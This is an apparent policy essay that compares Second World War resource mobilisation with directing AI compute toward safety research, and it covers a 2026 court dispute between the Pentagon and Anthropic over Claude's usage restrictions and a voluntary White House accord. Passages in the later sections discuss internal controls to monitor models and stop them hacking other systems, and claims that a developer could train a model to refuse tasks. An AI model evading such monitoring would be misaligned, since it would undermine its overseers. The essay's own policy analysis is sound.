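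Procurement officers also had good reason to exaggerate, since they lost nothing by claiming a higher rating and nobody blamed them for shortages in someone else's programme. Some shipyards held steel that they couldn't use for 18 months while the country urgently needed escort ships to fight submarines. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, stopped briefly because materials ran out.

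Much of the trouble came from the services asking for more than industry could produce. In January 1942, their programmes for the year added up to about $60 billion, while the War Production Board estimated that the country could produce about $40 billion. Output beat the estimate by 10 percent but was still far below the target. The Army cut its own supply programme for 1942 from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, which was about what it received.

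Cutting the targets helped production because factories stopped using scarce parts for weapons they couldn't finish. According to HistoryNet, the board's economists had pressed for the cuts by adding up the available steel, copper, aluminium and rubber, whereas the military thought in terms of the tanks and landing craft it wanted. The command powers were of limited use until officials had done this arithmetic and the services had accepted the result.

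Another proposed remedy was to put one man in charge of each scarce product. William Jeffers, a railway president, became rubber director in 1942 and pushed hard for new synthetic rubber plants. But the plants needed many of the same components as aircraft and escort ships, so his success could slow other urgent programmes. The War Production Board kept control of the materials and components that both his plants and the rest of industry used.

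### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

The board first tried to allot materials to each factory directly. From October 1942, about 10,000 of the larger war contractors had to report everything they needed, and officials in Washington then had to decide what each could buy. The paperwork was overwhelming, and large companies and the Army attacked the system as unworkable.

Its replacement was the Controlled Materials Plan, which Ferdinand Eberstadt, a vice chairman of the board, announced in November 1942. He drew partly on Britain's system for allocating steel. At first the plan directly controlled only steel, copper and aluminium, in the forms manufacturers bought, such as sheet and bars. It took partial effect in April 1943 and full effect in July, the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) reported that August.

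Every three months, about a dozen government bodies, including the Army, the Navy and the agency responsible for civilian supplies, submitted their requirements, which they calculated from bills of materials listing how much metal went into each product. A committee at the board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each body a fixed amount. The Army or Navy then divided its amount among its main contractors, and each contractor passed some on to its suppliers.

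Suppose the Army wants 1,000 tanks that need 30 tons of steel each, and trucks that need another 20,000 tons. It asks for 50,000 tons and is allotted 40,000. It could then build 800 tanks with 24,000 tons and use the remaining 16,000 for trucks. The tank maker might keep 15,000 tons and pass 9,000 to the companies making engines and guns. Because total allotments roughly match what the mills can produce, each company can expect to receive its steel.

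The fixed amounts also discouraged exaggeration within each service. Under priority ratings, the Army could call both its tanks and its trucks urgent. Under the new plan, every extra ton for tanks left a ton less for the Army's trucks, so its officers had to choose, and they knew much more about that choice than the board did. The services could still inflate their initial claims, so the board's staff reviewed those claims.

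The government steered most of the economy by controlling three metals, because almost every factory needed at least one of them. *Full Tide of War* compares the metals to a rudder. A company that wanted to build washing machines might have the money, workers and electricity, but it couldn't build them without steel. Once it gave up, the workers and electricity were available for something else.

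The plan worked less well for components. A shipyard could have all its steel and still wait months for valves or motors. The board added separate schedules for critical components in 1943, but the most detailed version required so much paperwork that officials dropped part of it in February 1944. Officials can direct an economy by controlling a few inputs only if other inputs don't run short first.

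The plan's contribution to total output is also easy to overstate. Tank production rose from about 4,000 in 1941 to 25,000 in 1942, and aircraft production reached about 48,000 in 1942, before the plan began. New factories, enormous orders and the ban on civilian goods better explain that first surge. Aircraft production then doubled by 1944, and the plan probably helped by preventing the stoppages of 1942 from getting worse as the economy approached its limits. *Full Tide of War*, which calls the wartime controls an extraordinary success, is the government's account of its own work.

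### Workers and scientists

The government never controlled workers as firmly as it controlled metals. Roosevelt set up the War Manpower Commission under Paul McNutt in April 1942. The commission influenced which workers the military drafted, directed job seekers to war plants through public employment offices, and in some areas made it hard for war workers to change jobs without a release. But it couldn't order a civilian to take a particular job.

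National service bills would have let the government compel civilians to do war work, but none became law. Roosevelt asked for one in January 1944. The House passed a limited bill in February 1945, but the Senate rejected the final compromise in April. Unions and employers' organisations both opposed compulsion, even during a widely supported war.

The government moved workers mainly by changing which jobs existed. Detroit's car workers went into arms production because nobody was hiring them to make cars. In 1944 McNutt opposed letting factories return to civilian goods because he expected new civilian jobs to discourage people from moving to places where war plants were short of workers.

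Scientists mostly joined through personal recruitment and contracts. In June 1940, Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, won Roosevelt's approval for a new committee on military research, which became part of a larger research office a year later. *Industrializing a small field*, an August 2026 essay on AI safety, recounts that Bush personally recruited the presidents of MIT and Harvard, the head of Bell Labs and a dean at Caltech, who helped bring in others.

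Bush's office paid universities and companies to do the research, and the scientists remained employees of those institutions. MIT's radar laboratory, which opened in late 1940, grew to nearly 4,000 people. Many of its first recruits were nuclear physicists with no experience of radar, yet they had a crude working system within months, helped by a British invention that generated powerful short radio waves. Able researchers can therefore change fields quickly if the new problem uses skills they already have and someone gives them a good starting point.

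The Manhattan Project also had to persuade scientists to join. The Army planned to make the Los Alamos scientists officers, but several of the physicists it most wanted objected to working under military discipline. The laboratory instead opened in 1943 with civilian scientists, under a contract with the University of California. Compulsion still helped, because the Army assigned drafted soldiers with technical training to the project, and civilian scientists knew that war work could keep them out of the draft.

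*Industrializing a small field* argues that AI safety funders should copy Bush by approaching whole research groups with money instead of waiting for applications. It points out that the chairman of the first American uranium committee locked an important British report in his safe without showing it to his colleagues. An energetic leader with authority clearly made a difference. But Bush recruited during a world war, when many scientists already wanted to help and few companies were competing for their time. A safety funder must compete with AI developers that offer high pay and access to the best models.

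### Profit or public direction

Historians disagree about which part of this system deserves the credit. Arthur Herman, in *Freedom's Forge* (2012), emphasises executives such as Knudsen and their companies' engineering skill. Mark Wilson, in *Destructive Creation* (2016), gives much more weight to public money, government-owned plants and official control. UNC Charlotte's *Historian’s Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II* reports that Wilson also found that companies fought wartime regulation and ran a publicity campaign that praised their own contribution and dismissed the public sector's.

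Paul Koistinen, in *Arsenal of World War II* (2004), describes an economy run largely by the armed services and big corporations, with labour and small business in a much weaker position. He treats the presence of executives in government agencies as evidence of how far private interests shaped public power. Wilson rejects the idea that the war created a military-corporate alliance and puts more weight on the conflicts between business and government.

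Herman's case is strongest on production methods. Officials could pay for a bomber plant, but Ford's engineers had to work out how to keep it running through hundreds of design changes. His case is weaker on investment and on ending civilian production, because companies were reluctant to risk their own money on war plants and kept making cars until the government stopped them. Profit mattered throughout, but the government guaranteed much of it. The record therefore fits Wilson's account better than one of free enterprise, though it doesn't support the idea that officials could have run the factories themselves.

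The mobilisation also suggests that incentives work well for creating new capacity, while orders work better for taking existing capacity away from profitable work. A government that wanted more chips for safety work could pay for new data centres, much as the Defense Plant Corporation paid for factories. But the car makers' behaviour in 1941 suggests that payment alone may not persuade frontier developers to give up chips they are using for capability work.

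### Chips compared with steel

Compute resembles a rationed metal in that every frontier developer needs it, it is scarce, and it comes from a few suppliers. A government could add up the available chip-hours each quarter and allot them to testing bodies, alignment teams, customers and capability work. It wouldn't have to choose individual experiments, just as the War Production Board didn't decide how much steel went into each tank.

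But the wartime planners knew what they wanted to make, and nobody can write a bill of materials for a discovery in alignment. If the tank maker in the example diverted 3,000 tons of steel, the Army would eventually notice that 100 tanks were missing. A developer that used chips allocated to alignment for capability work might leave no obvious shortfall, because safety work is hard to count.

Rationing, like limits on total training, would therefore work better for pacing AI development than for raising safety's share of compute. Quarterly allotments also suit tank production better than research, because a research team may abandon an experiment after a week and need ten times as many chips for the next one.

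The wartime economy also had one dominant buyer, the government, although the Army and Navy often behaved like rivals. Car makers that lost their civilian market had government contracts to replace it. Frontier AI developers sell to millions of customers, but almost nobody buys alignment research. If the government took their chips without paying for the safety work, the chips would sit idle, as Knudsen feared workers would in 1941. The government would need to have funded projects and willing researchers ready before it gave the order.

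War gave the government legal authority and public support it had lacked before Pearl Harbor. Congress passed the First War Powers Act within two weeks of the attack, and companies that had resisted a partial cut in car production accepted a complete ban. The Defense Production Act provides some similar powers without a declaration of war, but it can't create the same agreement about the danger.

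Even with that agreement, more than three years passed between the first advisory commission and the full Controlled Materials Plan. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) hearing on mobilisation, a speaker warned that the build-up began long before the war and took years to produce significant results, and called it a useful model but "not a blueprint". Some of the time before the full plan went on building factories and machine tools, which a transfer of existing chips wouldn't require. Officials spent much of the rest learning who needed what, cutting impossible programmes and fighting over who was in charge. If AI developers automate their research by 2028, as some of their leaders expect, a government that began in late 2026 would have at most about two years to mobilise compute.

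## Whether governments would use command powers for safety

A government that spent those two years learning to direct compute would also have to want to use that power for safety. An official who can reserve 20,000 chips for alignment experiments can also reserve them for intelligence analysis or training a more powerful model. In February 2026, the American government threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make a frontier developer remove its limits on the military's use of its AI.

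### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon had accepted those terms and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

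That autumn, the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

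Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from certain government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute* reports that Amodei publicly described the same threats two days after the meeting.

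Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation in early March was much narrower. Anthropic's chief executive told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts.

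The department seems to have wanted Claude throughout. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official negotiating with Amodei wrote to him that "we are very close here". By April, the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

### The government's argument

The government mainly argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights. It says a commander who relies on Claude can't have it refuse an instruction during an operation because its developer disapproves. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said company leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

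In his written case for the designation, Michael went further and warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for national security users, after delivering it. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts or switch off a model the department is running, but it trains each new version and could train one to refuse.

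Two courts reached different conclusions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to bar military contractors from all dealings with the company. She accepted that the department may choose its AI supplier, but saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She noted that the threat to use the Defense Production Act was hard to square with the designation, since the threat implied that the company was essential to national security and not a danger to it.

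The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and the company had to challenge that designation in Washington. The D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law before Judge Lin covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the second law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that this includes a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. The majority pointed out that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. One refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve it.

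Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that under the ruling a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

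On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to refuse, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI. On 18 November, the government also opposed a rehearing, and the designation still stands.

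### What officials do with power over AI

The government's argument is a reasonable defence of its right to choose a supplier, but a much weaker reason to compel a company that had offered to leave. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the law also affects safety work, because training a model to refuse dangerous tasks is one of the main safeguards developers build. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A developer that wants federal contracts therefore has some reason to make its models refuse less.

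The dispute doesn't show that a government would cut alignment research. It concerned how the military could use a finished model, and the military has its own reasons to want AI that follows instructions reliably. President Biden had used the same Act in 2023 to make developers report safety tests. One use of the Act for safety and one threat to use it against a developer's safeguards are far too few cases to predict what the next president would do.

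The Trump administration has also held models back. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. She describes a process with few rules and little transparency. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the White House would not say whether it would publish its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. These interventions are evidence that an administration hostile to regulation will still restrict AI when it sees a security threat, but delaying a release doesn't divert compute to safety work.

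A rough calculation shows how much depends on who is in charge. Suppose developers give 6 percent of their research compute to safety. A safety-minded government with command powers would raise that to 30 percent, and one that wanted to win a race would cut it to 2 percent. If the chance of the safety-minded government is *q*, command raises the expected share when

30*q* + 2(1 − *q*) > 6

which is true if *q* is above about 14 percent. On these invented figures command looks like a good bet, because developers give safety so little that there isn't much left to cut. But a government in a race could do more damage than the lost 4 percentage points. It might pool every developer's chips into one faster project, keep outside evaluators away and order the removal of safeguards, as Hegseth tried to do with two of Anthropic's.

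### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety agreement that contained no commands. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes its four commitments. The companies and officials met on 3 December and set dates for those commitments.

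| Commitment | Date set in December | Resources it would use |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and to stop them from hacking other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Compute and engineers for monitoring |
| An internal team to check that the controls work and fix problems | 31 December 2026 | Safety staff |
| Independent assessments by an outside auditor or evaluator | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Money, and staff time to answer questions |
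| An independent board committee to oversee the controls and audits | First review by 31 January 2027, as an aim | Directors' time |

The companies did not promise a specific amount of any of these resources, so an internal team could have three people or three hundred, and they face no penalty for falling short. They also do not share an auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company's clean audit may mean less than another's. However, they agreed that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law as the technology develops.

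CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the December dates from a White House statement. The dates improve on the original text because journalists can check in January whether each company has an auditor. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). That makes it easier to agree on audit standards, but it lets the companies write the standards they will be judged against.

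### What employees and Amodei asked for

In July, by contrast, employees of frontier developers had asked the American government to help develop the "technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", which they wrote that the world lacks. Nolan reports that the signers of their text, *Pacing the Frontier*, included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

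The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. On this view, no company can credibly slow down alone. Each of the accord's four commitments applies inside a single company, so a developer could keep them all and still have no way of knowing whether its rivals had moved any compute to safety.

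Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes further than the letter. He wants the government to help frontier developers agree on "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times. He was still asking for government help seven months after Hegseth's ultimatum, but he wanted officials to enforce an agreement among rivals, not to decide what Claude should be willing to do. However, a government able to enforce a limit on AI progress would also have considerable power over the companies in other disputes.

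### The antitrust problem

Developers that coordinate without government help could break the law. Under the Sherman Act of 1890, competitors may not agree to restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is one of the clearest violations. A company can slow its own research, but if three companies agree to slow down together, customers or the Justice Department can sue. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses.

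A safety motive is not a reliable defence under antitrust law. In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Justice Department sued, and in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument. The judges held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so an industry can't excuse an agreement by claiming that competition is unsafe. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same claim.

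Antitrust law is more lenient toward agreements to do more research. Since 1984, courts have had to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and partners that notify the government risk paying only actual damages. Two developers could probably set up a shared alignment laboratory and each give it 10,000 chips. Promising each other to take those chips from capability work would be riskier, because they would be agreeing to compete less. Even exchanging figures on how each company divides its compute could create legal risk, since rivals can use such figures to coordinate their plans.

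Amodei therefore wants the government to give frontier developers waivers from antitrust law. Altman doesn't think the companies need to wait for an exemption before they act on safety. Both could be right, because a company can bring in outside evaluators and improve its monitoring without a rival's agreement, but it can't set a shared limit on speed that way. Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act could also protect the companies.

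But a waiver could easily protect a cartel. Suppose three developers agree to delay their next models by six months, and each saves $2 billion in training costs. Their customers have no better alternative, so none of the three has to cut prices. If the companies spend the savings on alignment research, the public gets safety work in return for the delay, but if they keep the money, customers are worse off and the only safety benefit is the extra time.

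American car makers had a joint programme to develop pollution controls. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest companies and their trade association, alleging that they had used the programme to delay the controls. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could misuse a waiver in a similar way, so officials who grant one would need to check that the compute moves to safety work, which they can't currently do well.

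Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to the whole idea. According to the Lithuanian news site Diena.lt, he accepts that AI needs safeguards but argues that the real dispute is over who writes them, who may take part and whose interests they protect. He accused the dominant American developers of using safety as a pretext to build a "cartel". In his response to Amodei's essay, he wrote that a few companies from one country would decide how fast the technology may advance.

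Gomez has a commercial reason to object because he competes with these companies, but he could still be right. His complaint also applies to a plan that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on together. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. It would test the most powerful systems before release, and the industry would provide most of its funding so that it could hire excellent technical staff and pay for large-scale tests. It could move a lot of money and compute to testing, and a mandatory levy would stop any developer from leaving the cost to its rivals. But the companies funding it would want a say in the tests, and smaller developers might not get one.

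### Rules that large developers already meet

A related suspicion is that large developers ask for regulation because they can comply easily. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* says that a well-resourced developer already does everything OpenAI wants Congress to require, so a national law would mainly burden smaller companies.

OpenAI has a partial answer, because Lehane would exempt start-ups and small developers. But the exemption wouldn't help a developer about to join the few companies covered, and that is the kind of rival an established company has most reason to fear.

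The suspicion is also a poor argument against the rules themselves. A duty that OpenAI already meets would still bind a careless competitor and stop OpenAI from dropping the practice later. But such a duty can't move many more resources to safety at the companies that asked for it. A minimum safety share well above what they now spend would do that, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic included one in its 2026 proposals.

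### What a bargain might contain

Industries that accept government direction usually get something for it. American manufacturers got tax write-offs, guaranteed fees and government-built factories in the Second World War. Nuclear operators got legal protection from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited liability for an accident to $560 million, with the government covering up to $500 million of it. Congress passed the act because companies wouldn't build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them.

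AI developers could ask for both kinds of help, along with an antitrust waiver, a national law that overrides state rules, and faster approval for data centres. They may get some of this without giving much in return. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump supported building more data centres when he announced the accord, in which the companies promised no specific amount of safety work.

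Some concessions would weaken developers' existing reasons to be careful. In the invented example from the start, a precaution was worth $20 million to a developer that would bear $20 billion of the harm from an accident. If Congress capped its liability at $5 billion, the same precaution would be worth only $5 million. A government that offered a cap would therefore need a binding rule that restored at least as much safety work as the cap discouraged. Guaranteed purchases of safety research don't have this drawback, because the developer is paid only if it does the work.

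Developers and their investors also spend money to influence AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against state AI rules, has pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor, according to The Next Web. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The fund announced more than $100 million in commitments when it launched in August 2025. On the other side, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

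These sums are small compared with what a strict rule would cost. Under a one-third minimum, the illustrative developer with a $10 billion research budget would have to move $2.8 billion a year to safety. If it counted all of that as a loss, spending $100 million on politics would pay for itself within a year by making the rule 4 percentage points less likely. Companies have much less reason to fight a modest reporting duty, which may be why such duties are the ones that pass.

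### Foreign rivals

Politicians most often object that China will overtake America if America restrains its own developers. How serious this objection is depends on how much the policy slows capability work. The results below assume that Chinese developers keep advancing at the Americans' current pace, that America leads by four to eight months, as AI Futures Project estimates, and that Gan's square-root assumption holds.

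| American policy | New pace of capability research | Time until a four-month lead is gone | Time until an eight-month lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a fifth of capability compute to safety | 89% | About 3 years | About 6 years |
| Spend a third of the research budget on safety | 84% | About 2 years | About 4 years |
| Limit capability work to 5 percent of all compute, as in AI Futures Project's example | 45% | About 7 months | About 14 months |

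One country can therefore move a substantial amount of compute to safety by itself without losing its lead quickly, but deep pacing would use up a four-month lead in well under a year. These estimates may be too pessimistic, because Chinese companies that copy American models would slow down too, or too optimistic, if automated AI research speeds up a rival in China or someone steals the weights of an American model.

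For deeper restraint, Amodei describes several possible agreements with China and other authoritarian governments. He thinks a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side its deterrent. He considers an agreement to substantially slow all AI development the hardest to reach. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic" in the current world.

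After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway model for an attack by the other, but it doesn't limit AI development in either country or commit either government to spend more on safety work.
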